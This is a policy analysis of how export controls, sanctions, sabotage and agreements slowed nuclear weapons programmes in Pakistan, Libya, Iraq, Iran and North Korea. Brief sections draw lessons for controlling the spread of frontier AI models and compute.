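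Pakistan gave up its plans for a simpler, single-tube machine and had to redesign the rest of its enrichment programme around Khan's. Kemp, cited by Montgomery, estimates that this took six years, compared with an average of two for simple designs that countries developed themselves. The engineers made so many compromises that the finished machine performed worse than the simple ones other countries had built.

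The four-year difference only roughly measures the harm, because it compares a difficult machine with an easy one, and Pakistan with mostly richer countries. Pakistan lost the time mainly because it chose the wrong design, not because of export controls, although secrecy probably contributed by denying it complete documents and experienced engineers.

Iraq got much better help. According to Wood and colleagues, it began a secret centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987 and struggled until several disaffected German engineers joined. By January 1991 it had built and tested a modified version of an old Urenco machine. Kemp finds that only two programmes, Iraq's and South Africa's, got foreign help that was good enough and came early enough to speed them up, and that in both cases it came from experienced German engineers.

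Khan's customers were also easier to catch because they all needed the same parts, and orders for those parts exposed them. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked centrifuge parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, which the authorities then intercepted.

Pakistan built its first bomb with centrifuges and North Korea also acquired them, so Montgomery is too generous in calling the overall result a success for nonproliferation. Kemp agrees that Khan's help often held his customers back, but warns that if governments shut down the black market, the next country may build a simple machine at home, without foreign suppliers who might expose it.

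The disagreement is partly about how future governments will behave. Khan's customers wanted a shortcut and lacked confidence in their own engineers. A government that trusts its engineers could choose the simple centrifuge, which has usually been quicker to develop and is much harder to detect.

### Libya's unused centrifuges

Libya had started its own centrifuge programme before it turned to Khan for drawings and parts. Khan later said that his Libyan and Iranian customers lacked the infrastructure, trained workers and technical know-how to use what he sold them. Libya's programme failed even though American intelligence missed it for about sixteen years. After the seizure of the BBC China, Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and it surrendered parts that ended up at Oak Ridge, according to the Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge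 Age*.

Libya owned centrifuge technology for years without being able to enrich uranium for a bomb. Kemp blames this mainly on Libya's inability to organise a stable development programme. Montgomery adds that Khan's customers received used and broken parts, and that Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip. A more determined government with better parts might have succeeded, so Libya is an imperfect test of what a country can do with bought technology. Still, Libya's failure and the other programmes suggest that skilled people mattered more than documents.

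| Programme | Main source of the design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1960 | Zippe's work in Virginia | Machine ready for mass production in about 15 months |
| Australia, from 1965 | Own development | Working cascade in almost six years, with at most six staff |
| Pakistan, from 1975 | Stolen drawings | About six years |
| Iraq, from 1987 | Old Urenco design, with experienced German engineers | Machine built and tested in about three and a half years |
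| Libya | Khan's drawings and parts | Never succeeded |

### What carries over to AI software

Methods for training AI models leak much as centrifuge designs do. Zippe's reports were public before anyone tried to classify them, and a published AI paper is just as hard to take back. Engineers also take their knowledge of these methods with them when they change jobs. A country that tries to train a frontier model from papers alone may struggle as Pakistan did, because papers often leave out failed experiments and the reasons for particular choices. Hiring people who have already trained such a model would probably help more, as hiring centrifuge experts did in Iraq.

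Model weights differ from centrifuges because running a model does not take the skills needed to train it. The closest nuclear equivalent is a complete enrichment plant that arrives ready to run, a kind of sale Kemp thinks North Korea or Iran might make. But unlike a plant, a weights file can be copied almost for free. If Libya had stolen a model, there would have been no shipload of parts to intercept. It could have used the model if it had the computers, though it would still have struggled to train a better one.

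Even a well-designed bomb needs kilograms of enriched uranium, which governments can still guard after the design has leaked. AI software has no such ingredient; compute comes closest, but chips are not used up when a model runs, they work equally well for civilian purposes, and customers can rent them by the hour.

A government that only wants to stay ahead can gain more from delaying the spread of AI than it could from delaying that of centrifuges. Kemp points out that the technology needed for nuclear weapons has stayed the same while countries' industrial skills have grown. A 1960s centrifuge can still make weapons-grade uranium, so building one gets easier every year and is just as dangerous as before. Frontier AI keeps improving, so a country that took six years to copy today's best model would end up with a very outdated one.

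## Sanctions and the pace of nuclear weapons programmes across countries

Besides controlling exports, governments can impose sanctions on a state that pursues nuclear weapons, for example by cutting off aid, loans, trade or military support. Political scientists have compared the known programmes to find out what slowed or stopped them. Programmes have succeeded less often since 1970, though probably not mainly because of sanctions. American sanctions have rarely stopped a programme already under way, but the threat of them seems to have deterred some countries that depended on the United States from starting one.

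### Fewer successes since 1970

In 1976 the strategist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty producing nuclear bombs. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found the opposite trend in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). He listed seventeen projects that governments had launched with the firm aim of getting a bomb, leaving out countries that only explored the idea. He measured the time from the decision to build a bomb until a successful test, usable weapons if there was no test, or the end of the project.

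| Launched | Succeeded (years taken) | Abandoned (years until then) | Unresolved in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | United States (3), Soviet Union (4), Britain (6), France (6), China (9), India (10), Israel (15) | None | None |
| 1970s | South Africa (5), Pakistan (18) | South Korea (8), Brazil (12), Yugoslavia (13), Libya (33) | None |
| Since 1980 | North Korea (29) | Syria (6), Iraq (9) | Iran |

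All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average according to Hymans, or seven and a half based on the durations in the table. Only three of the ten launched since then had succeeded, taking about seventeen years on average. That second average means little, because the three took five, eighteen and twenty-nine years, and South Africa was as fast as the early nuclear powers. The drop in the success rate is better evidence, because if chance alone had decided which ten of the seventeen projects succeeded, all seven early ones would have been among them only about 0.6% of the time.

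The slowdown is consistent with Kemp's finding that many countries developed a simple centrifuge in a couple of years, because a centrifuge is only one part of a weapons programme.

### Poor management as an explanation

Hymans considered several other explanations before settling on poor management. Lack of money doesn't fit the evidence, because Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s without making any highly enriched uranium, and the countries that succeeded had started with lower average incomes than those that failed. Nor does inexperience, since most of the later countries had already run a research reactor for years.

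The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, just as nuclear weapons programmes began to slow down. But Hymans points out in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the inspections and export bans that went with it were weak until the early 1990s. Iraq, for example, kept its project secret until the 1991 Gulf War. American sanctions cannot explain the whole slowdown either, since South Africa built its bomb in five years despite facing sanctions for most of that time.

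Hymans thinks the main change was in the kind of country that tried to build nuclear weapons. Most early projects were in developed countries, where settled rules made it hard for leaders to interfere in technical decisions. Most later ones were in developing countries whose rulers could overrule anyone and often promoted loyal followers over competent engineers. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the project in 1987. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Hibbs (2013) writes that Kamel abruptly switched to a different enrichment method, relied on black-market suppliers and intimidated scientists with unrealistic deadlines.

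China was poor, isolated and in political turmoil, but its project succeeded three years ahead of schedule. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran it and protected his experts from political interference. Foreign help did not make up for poor management in Argentina, where President Juan Perón put an Austrian physicist named Ronald Richter in charge of a secret laboratory in the late 1940s. Richter falsely claimed to have achieved controlled nuclear fusion, and Perón lost the support of Argentina's physicists.

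McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) published a debate about the book. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, noted that the Soviet Union finished second fastest although it had the kind of government that Hymans expects to fail. He also thought Hymans had dismissed rival explanations too quickly, such as how badly leaders wanted the bomb. The United States, which finished fastest, was fighting a world war at the time.

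Gaurav Kampani of Cornell University objected that Saddam had largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they still made little progress. He blamed Iraq's weak industry and shortage of technicians. He also asked why the same regime had managed to build missiles and chemical weapons.

Hymans replied that weak institutions make bad management likely but not certain, and that an exceptional manager like Nie can overcome them. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because any fast project in a badly governed country can count as a well-managed exception.

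Outsiders also helped end at least four of the six abandoned projects. The United States put pressure on South Korea, the Gulf War ended Iraq's project, Libya gave up its programme in return for sanctions relief, and Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. Poor management may explain why these countries had not built a bomb by then, but some might have succeeded with more time.

Still, if Hymans is even partly right, some of the longest programmes, such as Libya's, might have been just as slow without sanctions or export controls.

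### The selection effect

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) examines whether sanctions affect a government's decision to start or continue a nuclear weapons programme. It uses global statistics from 1950 to 2000, a dataset of American sanctions episodes, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller later expanded the work into a book, *Stopping the Bomb*. In a debate about the book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) report that sanctions against programmes already under way succeeded in only three of 22 cases.

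Miller argues that this low rate is misleading because of a selection effect. The governments with the most to lose from sanctions never start a programme, so they never appear among the 22 cases. Suppose ten states are interested in the bomb, and the United States threatens to sanction any that pursue it. Eight depend on American trade and protection, so they drop the idea. The other two go ahead and continue even after the United States imposes sanctions. The observed success rate is zero out of two, although the threat stopped eight of the ten states. Fuhrmann says that judging sanctions this way is like judging traffic laws only by the drivers who get speeding tickets.

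But the success rate would also be zero out of two if the other eight states had never seriously wanted the bomb. To tell these possibilities apart, Miller used a change in American policy in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible and the government began imposing them regularly. If the threat worked, it should have deterred the countries that relied most on American trade, aid and troops, and only after the change. Miller found this pattern. He adds that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1970s.

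Hymans's list fits this account fairly well. Six projects began in the 1970s but only four in the next three decades. Those four were in North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria, none of which depended on the United States. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) argues that deterrence by sanctions largely explains why fewer countries now seek nuclear weapons.

The main difficulty is that other things changed in the same decade. Julia Macdonald of the University of Denver pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group also dates from the mid-1970s. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) puts more weight on supply and argues that the spread of nuclear weapons depends largely on whether great powers can stop suppliers from competing for buyers. Miller replied that export controls do not explain why the change was confined to countries aligned with the United States.

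Miller's own evidence suggests that American pressure also worked on suppliers. Before 1980, European allies of the United States supplied seven countries, including Pakistan and Iraq, with technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. He found no clear case since then in which a European government backed such a transfer. If American pressure caused this change, it made supply-side controls more effective by dissuading allies from exporting the technology.

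The historian Jayita Sarkar doubted that the threat of sanctions was as consistent as Miller's theory requires. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, for example, the United States needed Pakistan's help and gave it military aid despite its nuclear programme. Miller accepted that there were exceptions but argued that American policy was still much stricter than before.

### South Korea and Taiwan

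South Korea and Taiwan are important to Miller's argument because they gave in after starting weapons programmes. Both relied on the United States for protection, but *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) notes that this did not stop them or Japan from taking steps towards a bomb.

South Korea cancelled its planned purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel in 1976, under American pressure. Taiwan promised the same year not to extract plutonium, but the United States remained suspicious. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been passing information to the CIA defected, and the United States made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied its plutonium.

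Miller thinks sanctions worked here because both governments had miscalculated. They had started their programmes before the new American laws and did not expect such severe consequences. On this view, sanctions can stop an existing programme if they turn out to be more likely or more painful than the target expected.

Macdonald offers two other explanations for Taiwan's persistence. Its leaders may have believed the threats but feared that the United States would abandon Taiwan whatever they did, or they may have thought they could keep the work secret. The events of 1988 fit the second explanation well. Miller concedes that he had few internal documents from the governments under pressure, so he often had to infer their beliefs from their actions.

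Success in both cases also depended on unusually strong leverage. South Korea and Taiwan faced hostile neighbours and had no other protector as strong as the United States, and few governments depend so heavily on the country pressuring them.

### The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. But countries choose whether to join, and some may have signed because they had no interest in the bomb, in which case the treaty did not restrain them. Others may have wanted a bomb but signed under pressure and then found it too hard to cheat.

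CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains how Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in 2016. They used each country's circumstances to estimate how likely it was to join the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a nearly sixfold difference.

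Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure, and governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide their intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Their study is probably the best statistical evidence that the treaty helped, but of the thirteen earlier quantitative studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

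Miller also found that treaty members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, but he doubts that the treaty was enough by itself. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes in the treaty's first six years.

### Limits of the data

All these studies depend on a small number of secret programmes, and researchers disagree about which ones to count. Taiwan is one of Miller's main cases but is not on Hymans's list. Hymans mostly used an existing dataset, but he removed Argentina, which he thinks never had a weapons project, and added Yugoslavia and Syria. He also judged North Korea's 2006 test a failure and dated its success to 2009, which added three years to the project's duration. He warns that all such lists are quite unreliable, though he found the same general trend in other lists.

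The effects of sanctions are also hard to separate from those of everything else governments do to stop a programme. Bell et al. (2023) describe American officials persuading allies, striking deals with hostile states and using civilian nuclear trade as leverage. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* adds military strikes, cyberattacks, assassinations and sabotage. If a programme stalls after several of these, no dataset can show how much each one delayed it.

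Sanctions may also fail because a government that expects them to continue even if it complies has little reason to give in. CNAS (2019), a Washington research institute, points out that Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programmes after the Gulf War but remained under crippling sanctions.

Neither Hymans nor Miller measured how many years sanctions add to a programme. Hymans timed the projects but did not isolate the effect of sanctions, while Miller looked at whether programmes started or stopped. Sanctions that delayed a bomb by five years without preventing it would probably count as a failure among his 22 cases. Mattiacci and Jones come closer to studying pace, because they estimate the chance that a state moves between having no programme, pursuing a bomb, acquiring one and giving up. They too find that international efforts against proliferation discourage states from starting, but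 they do not estimate how long sanctions delay a programme.

### Major powers and AI

Miller's findings give little reason to expect that sanctions would make a major power give up advanced AI once it had committed to it. The threat of sanctions worked best on countries that had not yet started a nuclear programme and relied heavily on the United States. China already has a large AI industry and does not depend on American aid or troops. It can also retaliate, which makes severe threats less believable. The 22 sanctioned nuclear programmes are the nearest comparison, and the countries that gave in, such as South Korea and Taiwan, depended far more on the United States than China does.

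The slowdown Hymans found is no more encouraging for a government that wants to hold back such a rival. He expects countries that let capable experts make the technical decisions to succeed fairly quickly, and all five major powers that launched nuclear projects before 1960 had a bomb within nine years. But those five powers began before the treaty or a credible threat of sanctions existed, so their record does not directly test the effect of either.

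The Cold War superpowers also shared an interest that may be missing in AI. Andrew Coe of Vanderbilt University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from other countries because each would have lost influence if its allies had acquired them. The two leading AI powers might agree to keep some dangerous capabilities from everyone else, but such an agreement would not help either of them hold back the other.

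Threats of sanctions could be more useful against smaller countries that rely on American chips and online services. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) found that civilian nuclear programmes make governments more vulnerable to sanctions, and dependence on foreign AI could have a similar effect. But the United States could tell its allies to give up the bomb while letting them keep their power reactors. Getting them to give up frontier AI would be much harder, because they want it for ordinary civilian purposes. If the United States threatened to punish only narrower acts, such as stealing model weights or passing restricted chips to a third country, allies would have to give up much less.

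## Iran and North Korea under sanctions

People who say that sanctions can slow a determined state but not stop it usually cite Iran and North Korea. North Korea has built dozens of nuclear weapons despite United Nations sanctions that began in 2006. When Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, Iran had enough enriched uranium for several bombs but had not built one. Shortages of special materials probably delayed Iran's better centrifuges by several years. But the clearest pauses in both programmes came from agreements in which each government accepted limits in return for aid or sanctions relief.

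### Iran's programme since 2006

Iran started with centrifuge designs from the Khan network. In December 2006 the UN Security Council banned sales of nuclear and missile goods to Iran, and by 2010 the Council had added an arms embargo, asset freezes and powers to seize cargo. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States penalised foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half within two years.

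| Date | Pressure on Iran | State of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | First UN sanctions | Iran starts installing centrifuges at its main plant, Natanz, two months later |
| 2007–2010 | Three more rounds of UN sanctions, and the Stuxnet cyberattack | 8,692 centrifuges at Natanz by November 2009, and enrichment to 20% from February 2010 |
| Early 2012 | Oil and banking sanctions begin | More than 9,500 centrifuges running |
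| Late 2013 | Oil and banking sanctions at their height | About 19,000 installed, roughly half of them running |
| 2016 to mid-2019 | 2015 agreement in force, though the US withdraws in May 2018 | At most 5,060 running at Natanz, 3.67% enrichment and a 300 kg stockpile |
| July 2019 to April 2021 | Renewed US sanctions | Enrichment above 3.67%, then to 20%, then to 60% |
| May 2025 | US sanctions continue during talks | About 18,000 centrifuges running, with 408.6 kg of uranium at 60% |
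| June 2025 | Israeli and American strikes | 440.9 kg at 60% on the day the attack began, unverified since |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions return | No inspections at the bombed sites |

The number of centrifuges understates Iran's progress, because each of the later models could do much more work. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 4,000 SWU. *Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) gives the average output of a machine at Natanz as about 0.75 SWU a year. At that rate, the 9,500 machines running in early 2012 could do roughly 7,000 SWU a year. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) estimates that by May 2025 the production plants could do about 47,000 SWU a year. Advanced models provided nearly nine-tenths of that capacity.

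Iran's stockpile mattered even more because it included uranium enriched to 60%. Turning that into one bomb's worth of the 90% material that bomb makers want takes only about 96 SWU. Lincy and Milhollin calculated that Iran could have enriched enough for five bombs in about a week. This was a theoretical minimum, and Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal and build working weapons around it.

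### Special steel and carbon fibre

The sanctions had their clearest technical effect on the materials in Iran's centrifuges. Its first model, the IR-1, performs poorly and breaks often. It has an aluminium rotor and bellows made of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. In 1994 Iran received drawings for a better Pakistani machine, the P-2, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2012). In about 2002 it began developing parts for its own version from carbon fibre, which is lighter and stronger than aluminium and so lets the rotor spin faster.

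Iran told inspectors that it could not make the P-2's steel bellows. Its first version of the machine, the IR-2, therefore had one short rotor and no bellows. The next model, the IR-2m, joined two carbon-fibre tubes with steel bellows. The IR-4 was the same size but had carbon-fibre bellows, which are harder to make and may fail more often. Albright and Walrond thought Iran had probably chosen carbon fibre because it was short of steel. Iran was also trying to replace the rotor's steel end caps with weaker aluminium ones, which would make little sense if it had plenty of steel.

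Good carbon fibre was also hard to get. Iran announced in August 2011 that it had started making its own, but Albright and Walrond judged the fibre too poor for rotors. In late 2012 authorities intercepted a ship from China carrying about 7,200 kg of Japanese fibre to Iran, according to Kyodo's *Japanese carbon fiber bound for Iran seized* (2014).

UN experts identified ten "choke point items" that Iran's enrichment programme needed, but Arms Control Association's *Sanctions Seen Slowing Iran Nuclear Work* notes that some were not under international controls. Iran also learned to buy goods that fell just outside the rules. The UN Panel of Experts (2014) found that most items in the cases it investigated were below the performance levels at which controls applied.

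In 2011 Albright and Walrond doubted that Iran had enough carbon fibre to build thousands of advanced centrifuges. By May 2025 it had installed more than 7,000 IR-2m centrifuges. Iran had been testing this model at a pilot plant since 2011 but began enriching with it at the main Natanz plant only in November 2020, 26 years after receiving the P-2 drawings. The 2015 agreement accounts for about five of those years, because it kept advanced machines out of the main plant. Iran's engineering problems account for some of the rest. The shortages probably delayed Iran by several years, but nobody has isolated their effect.

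Iran may never have been fully satisfied with carbon-fibre bellows. Burkhard and Albright write in *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel* that in 2021 an official Iranian video and inspectors' reports pointed to metal bellows in the newer IR-6 centrifuge, which had previously used carbon fibre. Iran may also have found a new source of steel by then.

### Stuxnet and other sabotage

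Stuxnet was a computer worm, probably made by the United States and Israel, that attacked the control system at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, and hid the changes from the operators. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009 and that Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them (about 12%) by February 2010.

The damage did not last long. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded in 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium, according to Iran Times. CBS News reported that a diplomat with access to inspectors' reports said Iran had quickly replaced broken machines despite the sanctions.

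Stuxnet also does not explain why the IR-1 kept performing badly. The centrifuge's average output fell from about 0.9 SWU a year to 0.75 in the year to August 2011, well after the attack. Worn parts and a weak design are more likely causes.

Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued that the Stuxnet attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its security. She pointed to the larger number of centrifuges and higher enrichment levels after the attack, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013). But Iran had planned to expand anyway, so the later growth is weak evidence that Stuxnet helped.

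Later attacks often came just before Iran expanded its programme. After assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%, which began in January 2021. An explosion cut power at Natanz that April, and within days Iran was enriching to 60%. Iran was also trying to press the United States to lift sanctions, so it might eventually have taken these steps without the attacks.

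### The 2015 agreement and the US withdrawal

The agreement between Iran and six major powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, reduced Iran's nuclear capacity more than the sanctions had. *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) reports that Iran shut down two-thirds of its centrifuges and cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98%. Before the agreement, Iran could have made enough material for a bomb in two or three months. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) estimates that, for at least ten years under the agreement, this would have taken at least a year if Iran used only its declared plants.

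Sanctions probably helped bring about the agreement. In 2011 a UN panel found that the early UN measures were slowing Iran's programme but not changing its leaders' decisions about enrichment, according to Fox News' *U.N. sanctions slow Iran nukes program*. The oil and banking sanctions hurt much more, and Iran accepted an interim deal in November 2013, less than two years after they began. But Iran had roughly doubled its installed centrifuges in the meantime, and the United States made an important concession by dropping its demand that Iran stop enriching altogether.

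Critics objected that the agreement's limits were temporary. Some would have started to expire in January 2026, after which Iran could have legally expanded its nuclear program. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, hoping for stricter terms. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then exceeded them one at a time. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, a level it had never reached before the agreement.

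Iran's programme therefore shrank during sanctions relief and grew after the relief ended. Sabotage and a change of president in Iran also affected the later period. Still, Iran made its fastest progress under harsh sanctions, which suggests that sanctions alone were not enough to hold the programme back.

### The strikes and the return of UN sanctions

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) says the strikes destroyed or disabled more than 20,000 centrifuges and badly damaged the factories that made them. They also hit plants that prepared gas for enrichment and turned uranium into metal. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought it extremely unlikely that centrifuges had survived at the three main sites, according to CSIS's *Disruption or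 Dismantlement*.

Iran may still have most of the uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attack began, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. The agency cannot say where any of this material is now. If Iran recovered the 60% uranium and built a single cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges, it could in theory enrich enough for one bomb in about a month. The centrifuges would need roughly 174 square metres and would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

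This helps explain why American intelligence estimated that the strikes, despite the destruction, had set Iran back by only up to about a year. Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026) reports that the estimate was the same the following May, after a second and larger war. Setting Iran back much further would require destroying or removing the uranium. FDD, a think tank that opposed the 2015 agreement, argues in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that the strikes did more than diplomacy ever had. The strikes did destroy far more equipment, but the agreement let inspectors check what remained.

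IAEA inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attack began. They have never seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, then agreed in September to a plan for resuming inspections.

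Meanwhile Britain, France and Germany had triggered a clause in the 2015 agreement that let them restore the old UN sanctions. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran said it would suspend the inspection plan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran formally ended the plan in November. Russia and China say the sanctions have no legal force, which makes it easier for Iran to evade them.

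Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The sides reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, but they made too little progress (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). By early December inspectors had still not returned to the bombed plants.

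| Measure | Main effect on Iran's programme | Approximate duration or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on centrifuge materials | Slower move to advanced machines | Perhaps several years |
| Stuxnet | About 1,000 centrifuges lost | Slower expansion for about a year |
| Oil and banking sanctions from 2012 | Pressure to negotiate, but no clear fall in enrichment | Less than two years before an interim deal |
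| 2015 agreement | Far fewer centrifuges and 98% less enriched uranium | Iran kept to the main limits for about three and a half years |
| Strikes of June 2025 | Known enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged | A setback of up to about a year, by the US estimate |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the American estimate is of the time needed to build a weapon, while the agreement's duration is how long Iran kept to its limits. The measures also affected one another. For example, Stuxnet broke machines that Iran had to replace using materials it could not buy openly.

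### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

North Korea first planned to make bombs from plutonium extracted from the used fuel of a reactor at Yongbyon. In 1993 it threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States responded by threatening UN sanctions. Former President Jimmy Carter intervened, and in 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea halted plutonium production and readmitted inspectors. In return, the United States and its allies promised fuel oil, two nuclear power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and better diplomatic relations.

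The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. North Korea's existing reactor could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, so the freeze probably prevented about eight bombs' worth. North Korea also stopped building two much larger reactors and never finished them.

Neither side kept all its promises. North Korea secretly worked on uranium enrichment, using technology from the Khan network. The United States delivered fuel late, partly because Republicans in Congress opposed the agreement, and work on the new reactors fell far behind schedule. The agreement collapsed after the enrichment programme came to light in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month.

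The agreement stopped the faster route to a bomb, which used plutonium, though critics regard the secret programme as proof that the agreement failed. North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, used plutonium and came less than four years after the inspectors left. Montgomery therefore thinks that Khan's centrifuges did not significantly speed up the first test, though they later helped North Korea build a larger arsenal. Without the freeze, North Korea might have tested a bomb in the 1990s.

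### Six nuclear tests and the UN's response

The Security Council tightened its sanctions after each nuclear test and after the main long-range missile tests.

| North Korean test | UN response |
|---|---|
| First nuclear test, October 2006 | Resolution 1718: bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods |
| Second nuclear test, May 2009 | Resolution 1874: wider arms embargo and a panel of experts |
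| Third nuclear test, February 2013 | Resolution 2094: tighter financial restrictions |
| Fourth nuclear test, January 2016 | Resolution 2270: inspection of all cargo and limits on coal and iron exports |
| Fifth nuclear test, September 2016 | Resolution 2321: a cap on coal exports |
| First intercontinental missile, July 2017 | Resolution 2371: full bans on coal, iron and seafood exports |
| Sixth nuclear test, September 2017 | Resolution 2375: a ban on textile exports and limits on oil imports |
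| Longer-range intercontinental missile, November 2017 | Resolution 2397: stricter oil limits, and North Korean workers abroad to go home by the end of 2019 |

North Korea's first nuclear test released less energy than a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the sixth released at least a hundred times as much as the first. Sanctions did not stop the country from improving its weapons. But they were fairly narrow for the first ten years, and North Korea had tested at least four bombs before the Security Council restricted most of its trade. The record is therefore evidence that sanctions cannot easily make a government give up weapons it already has, but it is weaker evidence that broad sanctions would have failed in 2006.

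North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017, but it has kept making them. SIPRI estimates that its arsenal grew from 50 warheads to 60 in the year to January 2026, and that it had material for at least 30 more (The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*). In August President Trump put the number at 57, and the next day South Korea's defence minister told lawmakers that the usual estimate was 80 to 120 (CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026)). The estimates may differ partly because some count assembled warheads and others count how many North Korea could make from its nuclear material.

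North Korea may soon produce warheads faster. Satellite images from April 2026 showed that a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon was essentially complete, according to The Cipher Brief's *That Other Nuclear Nightmare*. Victor Cha, a former American negotiator, thinks Kim Jong Un wants an arsenal as large as Britain's or France's, each of which has more than 200 warheads. At ten new warheads a year, North Korea would need about 14 years to build one that size, but the new plant could shorten that time considerably.

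### Substitutes for normal trade

North Korea reduced its need for foreign suppliers by making more of its own equipment. It chose Khan's better centrifuge, the P-2, and was probably making the parts at home by 2009, according to Montgomery. Iran, in contrast, had put thousands of the weaker IR-1 into service. North Korea had also spent years developing computer-controlled machine tools, which can cut metal parts precisely enough for centrifuges and missiles, so it no longer had to smuggle in every part. It still needed some foreign materials, and its orders for special aluminium tubes had given intelligence agencies an early clue to the centrifuge programme.

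Smuggling and front companies have supplied much of what North Korea cannot make. Millar and colleagues (2021) blame lax enforcement in China, which then handled more than 80% of North Korea's foreign trade. In 2026 James Byrne of the Open Source Centre, a research group, showed the Security Council satellite images of ships loading banned North Korean cargo and described a continuing pattern of violations (Ta Nea's *Στο Συμβούλιο Ασφαλείας του ΟΗΕ τα πυρηνικά της Β. Κορέας* (2026)).

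North Korea also earns money by sending workers abroad. About 36,000 to 101,000 remain overseas, nearly all in China and Russia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Up to 100,000 North Korean workers sent abroad*. They earned an estimated $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and the government took 80 to 90% of it. Russia gave some of them student visas to hide their work, and some were building military drones.

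Cyber theft can bring in even more. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, roughly two to three times the workers' estimated earnings for the year. The FBI blamed North Korea. Export controls are of little use against this kind of theft because the hackers don't need anyone to sell them anything.

Russia has become a more important partner for North Korea since it began using North Korean weapons and soldiers in its war against Ukraine. *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs* (Reddy, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Union imposed sanctions on Russian organisations that it accused of helping North Korea's weapons programmes. North Korea can now get help from a permanent member of the Security Council that voted for the UN sanctions.

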